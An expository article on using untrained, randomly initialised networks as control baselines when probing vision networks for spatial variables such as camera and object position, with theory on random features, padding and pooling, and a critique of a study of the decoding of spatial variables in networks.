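# Untrained and randomly initialized networks as baselines for decoding spatial variables

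## What an untrained-network baseline measures

Researchers often test whether a neural network has learned to represent some property of the world by fitting a simple decoder to the network's internal activity and checking how well it predicts the property. An untrained-network baseline is a control that repeats this procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, so none of the decoder's accuracy can come from training the network. The control is especially useful for spatial properties, such as a camera's position in a room or an object's location in a picture, because decoders can often predict them fairly accurately from the activity of random networks.

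Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, moved a simulated agent around a square patch of floor, two units on a side, in a virtual laboratory room. At each of 289 points on a 17 by 17 grid, the agent took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees. Each picture went through VGG-16, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, a task that does not obviously require knowing where the photographer stood. Luo and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the agent's coordinates from the network's activations, the numbers computed at each layer. The predictions were good even when they fitted the regression on 30% of the locations and tested it on others. When they gave the same network random weights, the predictions were worse but still much better than guessing.

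### Probes, scores and random networks

The regression in that experiment is a probe: a small model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a known variable from a network's frozen activations. "Frozen" means that the network's own weights stay fixed while the fitting goes on. If f(x) stands for the activations that an input x produces, a linear probe predicts the position as W f(x) + b, and fitting it means choosing W and b. A layer can have far more activations than there are examples, in which case plain least squares will happily fit noise. Most researchers therefore add a ridge penalty. They minimise the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, so that a larger λ pushes the probe's weights harder towards zero. (The choice of λ can favour the trained network over the random one, a complication for later.)

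Two scores recur in this literature. Held-out R² is the share of a variable's variance that the probe predicts on examples that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the mean position, and can be negative for a bad probe. Normalised position error is the distance between the predicted and true positions divided by the size of the area. In the square room used by Luo and colleagues, an error of 0.05 is 5% of the side length, or 0.1 units. Always guessing the centre of such a square gives an average normalised error of roughly 0.4. A result can look good on one measure and poor on the other because R² depends on how widely the positions are spread. Ten-centimetre errors barely lower R² in a sports hall but greatly lower it on a tabletop.

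An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are drawn at random and never change. A random projection is simpler, since it only multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, so each output is a random weighted sum of input values such as pixels. Random features are the outputs of a fixed random map, usually a nonlinear one, and only a linear readout of them is fitted. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) turned each point z of a square into 256 random features of the form cos(w·z + b), drawing each w and b once and keeping them fixed. An untrained network is in effect a random-feature map whose architecture engineers chose for another purpose.

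### Four sources of a good score

A probe can score well for four reasons. The input may already contain the answer in a form the probe can read. The architecture may transform the input in a way that makes the answer easier to decode, whatever the weights are. Training may have shaped the weights to make the answer easier to decode. Finally, the probe itself learns from labelled examples, and with enough parameters it can learn much of the mapping from input to answer on its own. Each of the usual controls removes some of these sources and keeps others.

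| Control | What the probe works from | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | Nothing; the guess ignores the input | The distribution of the target alone |
| Input baseline | Raw pixels or token identities | The input and the probe's fitting |
| Random projection | The input times a random matrix | The input, the number of dimensions and the probe's fitting |
| Untrained network | Activations under random weights | The input, the architecture and the probe's fitting |
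| Shuffled targets | Inputs paired with the wrong answers | The probe's fitting alone |

The chance baseline is the weakest of these controls, and even an untrained network can beat it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with probes for the state of each square. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network did better, which did not surprise the researchers, since they expected random weights to preserve some information about the moves. They considered the comparison between the random and trained networks more important, and with linear probes the trained network did only slightly better.

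Luo and colleagues used two chance baselines, a random guess and a guess at the centre, neither of which depends on the picture. Beating them shows that the pictures carry information about position, but not how much of the accuracy was already available from the raw pixels. An input baseline, which is a probe on those pixels, measures this. If it does as well as a probe on an untrained network, the architecture has contributed nothing that the probe can use.

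An untrained network both changes the number of dimensions of its input and transforms the input nonlinearly. Comparing it with a random projection helps separate these two effects. A linear probe on a random projection is still a linear function of the input, so even with unlimited data it cannot outperform the best linear probe on the input itself. If an untrained network scores clearly higher on held-out examples than a random projection of the same size, the improvement comes from the network's nonlinear steps or the wiring of its architecture.

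An untrained network keeps every source of decoding accuracy except training. Subtracting its score from the trained network's score, under the same protocol, gives the training gap. Kutluozen and colleagues measured this gap for DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images. Their probes predicted the positions of four people and two animals in computer-drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88 after training and 0.33 with random weights, though the random network reached 0.66 once they chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation. Training clearly contributed something, but the gap doesn't measure how much of the trained network's code comes from training, because training may have discarded the random network's way of carrying position and built another. R² also cannot exceed 1, so an untrained score near 1 leaves little room for a gap, whatever training did.

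Probe scores are comparable only when they are measured under the same protocol. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a network that learns to predict what happens next in a simple two-room arena, and fitted probes for the agent's position. Scores for a set of encoders ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974 in the training logs, but differed by only 0.0006 when Singh tested all the encoders in the same way. The R² under this common protocol was 0.9977, and similar values appeared after a single pass through the training data, even in runs where the network's predictor never converged. Position can evidently be decoded almost perfectly from a network that has failed to learn the task it was trained on.

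The probe's own fitting needs a separate control. One method is to break the link between inputs and targets and see what the probe can still learn. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does this for probes of physical state, using a control probe that has to predict shuffled targets from the simulator's true state. Language researchers use a related method, the control task of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are meaningless, a probe can only learn them by memorising words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this task with a probe of two hidden layers on the lowest layer of a language model. The probe got 96.3% of the random labels right, compared with 93.7% for real parts of speech.

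An untrained-network baseline does not measure how much the decoder itself contributes to decoding performance. One of the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* objected that fitting a decoder to coordinates in effect turns an object-recognition network into a navigation network. The authors replied that linear readout is standard practice in neuroscience, which is true, and that untrained networks supported decoding too, so the decoder could not be the whole explanation. But the same decoder is fitted to the same labels for both networks, so its success with random weights does not show how much of the performance comes from the decoder.

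### Why position is a special case

Position varies continuously, unlike part of speech, which is a discrete label that can't be inferred from a word's number in a vocabulary. A small step usually changes the view only a little, so the images from all the points of a floor form something like a continuous sheet in the space of possible images. A smooth map, even a random one, bends and stretches this sheet without scattering neighbouring points, so a probe with enough dimensions may then recover position on the floor. Luo and colleagues expected decoding to succeed for roughly this reason, the continuity of perception across locations and directions.

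The same continuity makes the usual held-out test easier than it sounds. In their experiment, the probe is fitted to pictures from 30% of the locations, about 87 points, with all 24 headings at each. A test point away from the edge has eight neighbours on the grid, so the chance that at least one of them is in the fitting set is 1 − 0.7⁸, about 94%. For most test pictures, the fitting set therefore contains a similar picture taken from a neighbouring point with the same heading, and the probe mostly has to interpolate.

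Smoothness does not make every spatial variable decodable. Two places that look identical produce identical activations in any network that processes one picture at a time. Small objects also change few pixels when they move. With the fixed ridge penalty, the random DINOv3 gave an R² of 0.41 for the people in the scenes of Kutluozen and colleagues and only 0.17 for the animals, which are smaller. Other spatial variables are not in the current view, and a smooth map of the present input helps little when the answer depends on what came into view several hundred steps ago. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports probes for the layout of a maze, which an agent can only piece together by exploring. The network tested was recurrent, so it carried a running state from one time step to the next. With random weights, even a four-layer probe did only marginally better than a constant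 answer, which is right 80.8% of the time.

### Where the control came from

Engineers used random recurrent networks as a practical tool before anyone used them as a control. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, trace the practice to reservoir computing, particularly the echo state networks of Jaeger (2001) and the liquid state machines of Maass and colleagues (2002). In reservoir computing, an input signal, such as speech, passes through a randomly initialised recurrent network, whose response is a rich nonlinear function of the signal. Engineers train only a model that maps this response to the output they want, which takes much less computation than training the whole network. The method works only because a random network keeps usable information about its input.

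The fact that probes can decode information from untrained networks also became a problem when language researchers began using them. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes could extract substantial linguistic information from untrained recurrent encoders. They suggested that the network's dynamics and regularities in the input together produce activations that are far from random. Voita and Titov report that Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the probe's training data before pretrained encoders clearly outperformed untrained ones.

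Chrupała and colleagues made the same comparison for speech networks. They surveyed earlier studies that had decoded phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from these networks, and found that none reported results for random weights. In their own experiments, they plotted the trained and untrained versions of each network together, with the raw acoustic input as layer 0 to serve as the input baseline. For a network trained to match spoken captions to images, a probe on single moments of speech separated trained from random weights only slightly. Pooling the activations over the whole utterance separated them much more clearly. The researchers concluded that studies of this kind should always report the random baseline.

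### Two readings of a high untrained score

If a probe recovers position almost as well from random weights as from trained ones, one interpretation is that the trained network's supposed spatial code is an artefact of the input and the architecture, and that training adds little. Luo and colleagues lean towards this interpretation and extend it to brains. Their untrained networks also contained units that met standard criteria for place cells and head-direction cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a certain place or faces a certain way. In their reply to the reviewers, they present the random network as a null hypothesis that researchers should have to rule out before claiming that a special spatial system exists.

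Alternatively, the accuracy test may be too weak to reveal a code that exists. A reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* objected that linear decoding of position from many units "is not a strong test of spatial information". The reviewer accepted the null hypothesis as useful but pointed out that one must also show that the real system does no better than the control. That seems right, and the trained VGG-16 did do better than the untrained one, which counts against the strongest form of the claim that the decoding is an artefact. eLife published the reviews, and its editors judged the evidence for the paper's conclusion about the brain "incomplete".

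Kutluozen and colleagues explain how a weak test could hide a real difference between networks. Position accounts for most of the variation in the activations of one kind of network, while in another it is one faint linear direction among many unrelated ones. A good probe decodes position equally well from both. Voita and Titov's control task shows a similar limitation of accuracy. Accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but when they counted the bits needed to learn the probe and transmit the labels, the total was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones.

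If the spatial code is an artefact, trained and untrained networks should also be similar in how much of their activity position accounts for, how few examples a probe needs, and whether the probe still works when the scenery changes. If the accuracy test is too weak, the networks should differ on these measures even where accuracy is equal. Which explanation is right may well vary from network to network. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes recurrent networks that learned to predict the next state of a game. After ordinary training, some of the game's variables were no easier to decode than from an untrained network. They became easier to decode only when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the networks for making certain other variables, such as the player's height and speed, linearly decodable.

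## Theory and simulation of why random weights preserve position

An untrained network cannot supply information about position that its input lacks. Its weights have nothing to do with where the camera stood or where an object lies, so anything its activations reveal about position comes from the image. Information theory expresses this limit as the data processing inequality. If P is the position, X the image and f(X) the activations, then

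I(P; f(X)) ≤ I(P; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. If the network gives every image a different output, the two sides are equal. If it gives two images the same output, it may lose information, and no later layer can recover it.

The inequality concerns only the amount of information, so a random nonlinear map can still make position easier or harder to decode with a linear probe.

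Most of the effects can be shown with a 64 by 64 image that is black except for one white pixel. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, trained convolutional networks to output the coordinates of such a dot. A linear probe can compute these coordinates exactly from the 4,096 pixel values. If each pixel's weight is its column number, the weighted sum is the dot's column, because only the white pixel contributes. A second set of weights gives the row in the same way. A probe trained on a limited number of examples may not find these weights, however.

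### Random projections keep distances

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows how few dimensions a random projection needs to preserve the distances between images. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove it in the following form. For any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, choose a number of dimensions

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

Then there is a map f into k dimensions that satisfies

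(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v. The map is a projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace, followed by a rescaling.

The room in the experiment of Luo, Mok and Love gives n = 289 × 24 = 6,936 views. For ε = 0.2, the formula requires about 2,040 dimensions, however many pixels each view has. The bound applies to squared distances, so the distances themselves stay within about 11% of their original values. At this k, however, the proof only guarantees that a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 1/n, so Dasgupta and Gupta repeat the draw until one succeeds. Researchers don't usually redraw an untrained network until its distances meet the bound. By the same tail bounds, using about 3,060 dimensions reduces the chance that a single draw fails to less than 1 in 6,936.

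Distances matter because a ridge probe's predictions depend on the images only through their inner products, and the distances between points (including the origin) determine those inner products. A ridge probe on a large enough random projection is therefore solving roughly the same problem as one on the pixels, and its accuracy should be about the same, whether the pixel probe does well or poorly.

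### Why one-pixel dots defeat the probe

Any two dot images differ in exactly two pixels, so the distance between them is √2 whether the dots are neighbours or in opposite corners. Suppose a researcher fits a ridge probe to 30% of the positions, about 1,229 images. Each pixel's weight affects the prediction for only one image, the one in which that pixel is white. If that image is not in the fitting set, the data do not constrain the weight, and the ridge penalty sets it to zero. The probe therefore predicts its intercept, which is close to the mean position, for every unseen dot. The held-out R² is about 0, even though some set of weights would decode every position exactly.

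A random projection doesn't help, since it keeps all these equal distances approximately equal. A random fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, doesn't help either. Each dot selects one column of the weight matrix, and the columns are independent, so the activations for neighbouring dots are no more alike than those for distant dots. Shuffling the pixels of all the images in the same way would destroy every neighbourhood but leave the probe's average performance unchanged.

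Blurring the dot into a 9 by 9 white square makes images of nearby positions overlap. Liu and colleagues built a dataset of such squares and point out that a single convolution with a filter of ones produces them from one-pixel dots. Two squares whose centres are a columns and b rows apart share (9 − |a|)(9 − |b|) white pixels if both offsets are less than 9. For horizontal offsets, the overlap is 89% of a square's 81 pixels at one pixel, 44% at five pixels and zero from nine pixels on. If the probe is again fitted on 30% of the positions, a square well inside the image overlaps with about 86 fitted squares on average, so the probe can predict its position by interpolating between them.

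Blurring does not help the probe to extrapolate. In one split, Liu and colleagues held out an entire quadrant of the canvas, which contains 784 possible centres. Of these, 400 are so far inside the quadrant that their squares share no white pixel with any fitted square, so a linear probe on the pixels again predicts its intercept. Trained networks also had trouble with this split. On the one-pixel version of the task, a four-layer convolutional network with fully connected layers had an average error of less than half a pixel when the test positions were scattered at random, but it failed completely on the held-out quadrant.

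### Random features and kernels

The overlap between two squares is a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. Kernel methods learn nonlinear functions from these similarities, but they are slow on large datasets because they compare every pair of examples. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) replaced the comparisons with a fixed random map and a linear fit.

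For each of D features, their map independently draws a random direction ω from a distribution that depends on the kernel and a random phase b between 0 and 2π, then computes √(2/D) cos(ω·x + b). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the entries of ω are standard normal. The inner product of the feature vectors for x and y is an average of D random quantities, each with expected value k(x, y), so it approaches the kernel as D grows. Rahimi and Recht show that, in a closely related version with a cosine and a sine for each draw, the inner product for a given pair of inputs is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 draws, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1.3%.

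The last step is a ridge regression on the features, which is also how researchers probe an untrained network. On a census dataset with 18,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht got an error of 5% in 36 seconds with 500 random draws, compared with 9% in 13 minutes for an exact support vector machine. They also found that cosine features did best on tasks that depend mostly on interpolation. Decoding position from a dense grid of views is such a task.

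The random features need not be cosines. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) defines them with a general function φ(x; w), which can be an ordinary neuron σ(w·x) with random weights w. As the number of features grows without limit, the readout can express any function of the form

f(x) = ∫ a(w) φ(x; w) dπ(w)

where π is the distribution of the random weights and a(w) has a finite mean square. These functions make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each has a norm, the smallest root-mean-square size of a(w) that produces it, and functions that need large readout weights have large norms. A real layer replaces the integral with a finite sum. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows, for bounded coefficients, that the error of this replacement shrinks in proportion to 1/√r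 for r features, so halving it takes four times as many.

Kutluozen and colleagues apply the theory to probes. Their first proposition concerns m coordinates, each a function in the kernel's space with norm at most B, and independent random features whose absolute value never exceeds K. If the number of features d satisfies

d ≥ mK²B² / (εδ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout predicts the coordinates with a mean squared error of at most ε. The proof is short. Write each coordinate as the integral above, and use its coefficients a(w), divided by d, as the readout weights on the d sampled features. The prediction is then an average of d independent terms with the right expected value, so its expected squared error is at most K²B²/d per coordinate. Markov's inequality turns this average over draws into a statement about a single draw.

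The proposition therefore implies that good linear decoding is always possible with enough random features, provided its assumptions hold. It can't establish whether 768 or 4,096 features are enough in a particular case, because B is unknown. For positions on a square with sides of length 2, and cosine features with K² = 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 (corresponding to an R² of about 0.985), the bound is 8,000 features if B is 1 and 800,000 if B is 10. For photographs of a room, B depends on how the scene turns positions into pixels, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer features may be enough.

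The proposition's other assumptions can fail too. Every coordinate must be a function of the image, which isn't true in rooms where two places look identical. The features must also be drawn independently, but units in the later layers of an untrained network share the random layers below them. Even when the assumptions hold, the proposition only shows that a good readout exists, and a probe may not find it from a few labelled positions. For example, with one-pixel dots, a perfect readout exists on the raw pixels, but the probe still fails on unseen positions.

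### How random convolutions blur

A convolution applies the same small filter at every place in the image, so its response to a dot is a mirrored copy of the filter, centred on the dot. Two nearby dots produce overlapping copies, but if the weights are random with mean zero, overlap alone doesn't make the two responses similar. At each shared place, the two copies contain different, independent weights. The products of these weights are negative as often as positive, so they cancel over many channels.

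The ReLU prevents the cancellation because it leaves no negative responses, so the products can only add up. Suppose a layer has many channels, Gaussian weights and no biases, and a probe reads every position in every channel. The similarity of two different dots is then their filter overlap, as a fraction of the filter's area, divided by π. With a 9 by 9 filter, this gives 0.28 for neighbouring dots, 0.14 for dots five pixels apart and 0 for dots nine or more pixels apart. The dots were all equally dissimilar in the input, but after the random layer their similarity falls with distance, as it did after the blur.

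It is a weaker blur, because each dot is still much more similar to itself than to its nearest neighbour. A ridge probe on these activations makes the same predictions as one on the blurred dots, scaled to unit length, with a ridge penalty of at least π − 1, or about 2.1. The effect of this penalty depends on filter size. If the probe is fitted on 30% of the positions, the overlaps between an unseen dot and all the fitted ones add up to about 24 for a 9 by 9 filter, which is much larger than the penalty, but only to about 2.4 for a 3 by 3 filter. With a single 3 by 3 layer, the penalty therefore pulls predictions strongly towards the mean. Stacking layers widens the region of the image that affects each unit, and four 3 by 3 layers reach as far as one 9 by 9 filter.

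### Pooling, padding and position embeddings

Many image networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its mean. For the dot, this mean is the sum of the filter's positive weights divided by the size of the map. It is the same for every position where the whole filter fits around the dot, so by the data processing inequality, no probe of the pooled activations can tell those positions apart, however flexible it is.

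The borders of the image are an exception. Suppose the layer has 3 by 3 filters and uses zero padding, a ring of zeros around the image that keeps the output at 64 by 64. A dot in a corner then falls under four placements of the filter, a dot on a side under six and any other dot under nine. After pooling, the 252 border positions can be told apart from the interior, but the 3,844 interior positions remain indistinguishable from one another. Each further layer of this kind extends the border region by one pixel.

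Zero padding also reveals position in images that contain no objects. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained to classify photographs and fitted a small convolutional readout to predict the horizontal coordinate of every location in the image. On entirely white images, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates was 0.873 for VGG-16 and 0.994 for a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network. A white image contains no information about horizontal position, so that information must come from the network. At the border, filters cover zeros as well as white pixels, and deeper layers can carry this difference towards the centre.

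When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.742 to 0.381. These encoders had trained weights, so the figures are not an untrained baseline. The closest result to one comes from applying the readout directly to the photographs, with no encoder. Its correlation was 0.012 without padding, 0.274 with one ring of zeros and 0.397 with two. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that networks cannot encode position without padding. This looks too strong given the 0.381 that remained in VGG-16, at least for networks that were trained with padding and lost it afterwards.

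Padding also encodes position unevenly. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020), a study of image-generating networks, reports that zero padding gives the corners distinct codes, while the difference between the codes for two places near the centre is uncertain or even zero. The pooled dot shows the same pattern. An untrained convolutional network with padding may therefore decode positions near the walls of an image much better than those in the middle, and an R² averaged over all positions would not show this difference.

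A trained network can use these border effects far more than a random one. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in the cells of a grid on a black canvas and trained a ResNet to name the cell. The network was right 100% of the time on grids of up to 7 by 7, even though it ended with global average pooling. Its channels had learned to encode location, so their averages still identified the cell. In a second network, which shuffled the channels at random after pooling, accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid was only 21.4%. Pooling therefore removes position only if the layers before it respond the same way everywhere in the image. Layers with random filters mostly do, except near the borders and when they skip pixels, which can make responses differ between odd and even columns.

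Some architectures provide position directly. Transformers process an image as a set of patches or a text as a set of tokens, and many add a position embedding to each element, which is a vector that depends on the element's place. Liu and colleagues gave convolutional networks two extra input channels that hold each pixel's row and column numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. These channels are constants, so an untrained network has them too.

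With such channels, a linear probe can recover the dot's position even after global pooling. For example, a filter that covers a single pixel might have random weight a on the image and random weights b and c on the row and column channels. A dot at row i and column j changes the filter's output there from ReLU(bi + cj) to ReLU(a + bi + cj) and leaves it the same everywhere else, so the pooled mean changes by the difference between these two values divided by 4,096. If a is positive, the difference is 0 on one side of a random line across the image and a on the other, with a ramp between them. Each additional filter gives another random ramp, so the pooled activations are random features of the dot's coordinates. Without the ReLU, the difference would be a wherever the dot was, and the pooled activations would contain no information about its position.

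The kind of embedding also matters. Row and column numbers vary smoothly, as do sine and cosine embeddings, so nearby places get similar vectors. A table of learned embeddings usually starts as independent random vectors, so before training, the embeddings of two neighbouring patches are no more alike than those of two distant ones. A probe on an untrained network with such a table can identify places in its fitting set, but the embeddings don't help it with places outside that set, just as one-pixel dots don't.

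### Depth and the scale of the weights

A few random layers can make neighbouring dots more alike, but many random layers make all images alike. Consider a wide fully connected ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, and let c be the cosine similarity of two inputs, meaning their inner product after scaling both to length 1. The similarity of the outputs is

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

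This is larger than c unless c is 1. Two images with nothing in common start at 0 and reach 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. The following table applies the formulas for very wide layers to the dot and the square at different horizontal distances between two positions.

| Representation | 1 pixel apart | 5 pixels apart | 9 pixels or more |
|---|---|---|---|
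| One-pixel dot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 by 9 square | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Dot after a random 9 by 9 convolution and ReLU | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Dot after 10 random fully connected ReLU layers | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Square after 10 random fully connected ReLU layers | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

For the square, the difference in similarity between near and far positions shrinks from 0.89 to 0.08 over ten layers. The activations still encode position, and a probe's intercept can remove their shared component. But the part that varies with position is small, so recovering it requires large readout weights, which a ridge penalty suppresses. A similar effect may partly explain the untrained DINOv3's low score, since Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the jump in its R² under a cross-validated penalty to the low variance of its features.

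The scale of the initial weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the length of the activation vectors but not the angles between them. The change in length matters when researchers keep the ridge penalty fixed, as many do, instead of adjusting it to match. The widely used software library PyTorch by default draws weights so small that each fully connected ReLU layer reduces the mean squared activation about sixfold. Ten layers reduce it by a factor of about 60 million, and a penalty that was negligible for the raw input can then make the probe predict practically the same value for every input. PyTorch also adds random biases, which are the same for every input and don't shrink along with the signal. In a deep network they come to make up most of the activation, so the activations for different images become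 similar even faster. Two researchers can therefore report quite different untrained baselines for the same architecture only because they initialised it differently.

### A simulation with known positions

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction about random features in a simulation where the position is known exactly. They drew points uniformly from a square with sides of length 2 and turned each into 256 cosine features, using the frozen random map described earlier. They fed these features into a small network with one hidden ReLU layer and a linear output layer, both of width h. They varied h from 4 to 1,024 and left the weights at PyTorch's random defaults. They then fitted a ridge probe with a penalty of 0.001 to the network's outputs, using 8,000 points for fitting and 2,000 for testing.

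The untrained network's held-out R² rose smoothly with width, was close to 1 by a width of about 100, and reached 1.000 to three decimal places at 1,024. The researchers also trained the same architecture to output the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, and it scored about 1 at every width. The gap between the trained and untrained scores is therefore substantial only in narrow networks and nearly disappears beyond a width of about 100, although the two networks still differ greatly in reverse predictivity and in how their variance is spread over directions.

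The simulation confirms that a random network of ordinary width can match a trained one, but the conditions were very favourable. The 256 input features are already random features of the position, so by the same theory a linear probe on them should do very well even without the network. They are also smooth. The researchers drew the entries of each w with a standard deviation of 3, so the expected similarity of two points is 0.96 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.01 at a distance of 1. With 8,000 fitted points, the average spacing is about 0.02, so nearly every test point has very similar neighbours in the fitting set. If the standard deviation were a hundred times larger, a test point would typically have almost no similarity to even its nearest fitted neighbour, and the probe would fail as it does with one-pixel dots.

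The width of 100 that was enough in the simulation does not carry over to images. The simulated input varies only with two coordinates, whereas a rendered scene also contains other objects that move, overlap and change colour. The untrained DINOv3 had 768 activations for such scenes, and its probes still performed much worse than those on the trained network.

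## Decoding viewer and object position from untrained vision networks

Untrained vision networks have supported good decoding of the camera's position but much weaker decoding of the positions of small objects. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel in an image, while moving one object changes only the pixels it covers or uncovers.

### The viewer's position in a virtual laboratory

The evidence on the camera comes from the simulated laboratory in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. Luo and colleagues decoded the agent's two coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. They fitted a separate linear regression to each of several layers, with a penalty on large weights, and varied the share of the 289 locations used for fitting. At a share of 30%, each regression is fitted to about 2,090 pictures and tested on the other 4,850 or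 so.

Luo and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They tested each network with weights trained to name objects and with random weights, and plotted the errors against the sampling rate.

| Network | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Lowest errors in the middle-to-late layers; second-last layer worse | Low errors, but higher than with trained weights; middle-to-late layers best |
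| ResNet-50 | Lowest errors in the middle-to-late layers; second-last layer gains less from extra locations | All layers beat both chance baselines |
| ViT-B/16 | Very similar errors at every layer | Accurate, with comparable errors at every layer |

VGG-16 is the only network for which they note that random weights did worse than trained ones. Their direct comparison of the architectures uses the second-to-last layer and 30% of the locations. That layer was one of the weaker ones in the trained VGG-16, so the comparison doesn't show this network at its best. The error bars come from resampling the locations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between random draws of the weights.

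The result for ResNet-50 is consistent with the theory, even though the network's second-last layer is a global average pool and pooling after random filters erases the position of a dot almost everywhere in the image. Moving the camera also changes averages over the whole picture, because a cupboard looks larger from nearby, hides different things behind it and may leave the frame. If a random filter happens to respond strongly to the cupboard's texture, its average response will be higher when the camera is close to the cupboard.

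The chance baselines are harder to beat for some variables than for others. For the coordinates, Luo and colleagues guess the centre of the square, which is the best guess that ignores the picture. For wall distance, they guess the distance from the centre to the wall. If the walls are the edges of the square, this is 1 unit, the largest possible value, and the guess is wrong by 0.71 units on average over the 289 grid points. A random guess between 0 and 1 is wrong by about 0.35 units, but always guessing 0.25 would be wrong by only 0.20. A probe could therefore beat both baselines for wall distance without using the picture, just by learning the average distance.

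Heading has a similar problem. The fixed guess is 90 degrees. If errors are counted as plain differences in degrees, that guess is off by 109 degrees on average, compared with 90 for a guess in the middle of the range. On the other hand, heading is an awkward target for a linear probe, because the views at 345 and 0 degrees are neighbours but the probe has to give them answers at opposite ends of the scale. The results for the two coordinates are the easiest to interpret.

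Information about position was also spread across many units. Luo and colleagues removed the units most strongly tuned to place, direction or walls and refitted the probe. The errors changed little, much as they did when the same number of units were removed at random. Removing the units with the largest probe weights increased the errors more, though decoding still worked. Random features should behave this way because each is a different random function of the view, so no small group is essential.

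### Is complexity the cause?

Luo and colleagues infer that spatial knowledge arises in any sufficiently complex system, whether or not its purpose is spatial. To support this, they would have to test something simple and find that it does worse. They did not fit the probe to the raw pixels, which would have been the simplest case to test.

It isn't obvious how well a probe on the pixels would do. Neighbouring grid points are 0.125 units apart, and the laboratory walls are between 2.8 and 5.55 units from the centre of the square. A sideways step of one grid point therefore shifts the view of a wall by only about 1 to 3 degrees, while the turn between two successive pictures shifts it by 15 degrees. Most of the variation between pictures must come from the heading, and the probe has to decode location from its smaller effect, using one set of weights for all 24 headings. The same step can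 shift the picture to the left at one heading and to the right at the opposite one.

A raw-pixel probe could still succeed by interpolating between pictures taken from neighbouring points at the same heading. Nonlinear features can help by giving more weight to similar pictures and less to dissimilar ones. The untrained networks may therefore improve on raw pixels, but the experiment can't show by how much.

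In the untrained VGG-16, the middle-to-late layers gave lower errors than the early ones, which are closer to the pixels. This is indirect evidence that some random processing helps. But the layers also differ in size, with about 400,000 activations after the second pooling step and about 25,000 after the fifth for pictures of the standard size. The scale of the activations can also change from layer to layer. With only about 2,090 pictures for fitting, both differences could affect a penalised probe, regardless of how complex the computation is. Repeated pooling also blurs the picture, which by itself makes interpolation easier.

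Luo and colleagues find the untrained transformer particularly striking because, unlike a convolutional network, it has few built-in assumptions about space. However, its first step multiplies the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values of a patch by a matrix to produce 768 activations. A random square matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so a linear probe on these activations can compute exactly the same functions as a linear probe on the pixels. Each later block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so much of this recoded image reaches the last layer.

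If the probe used the activations of all the patches, as the "long 1D vector" in the paper's methods suggests, the untrained transformer is close to the missing pixel baseline. Its similar accuracy at every layer would fit this. Its good scores would then suggest that the pixels are enough to decode position, which would undercut the argument from complexity.

### The reviewers' objections and the authors' reply

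In the published reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer raises a different doubt about the cause. The reviewer points out that the walls of the box around the agent seem to have strong oriented features that differ from view to view, which simple filters could use to identify the location. If so, the result might not hold in plainer surroundings. The authors replied that they had tested several architectures and spatial variables, but this doesn't answer the objection because every test took place in the same room.

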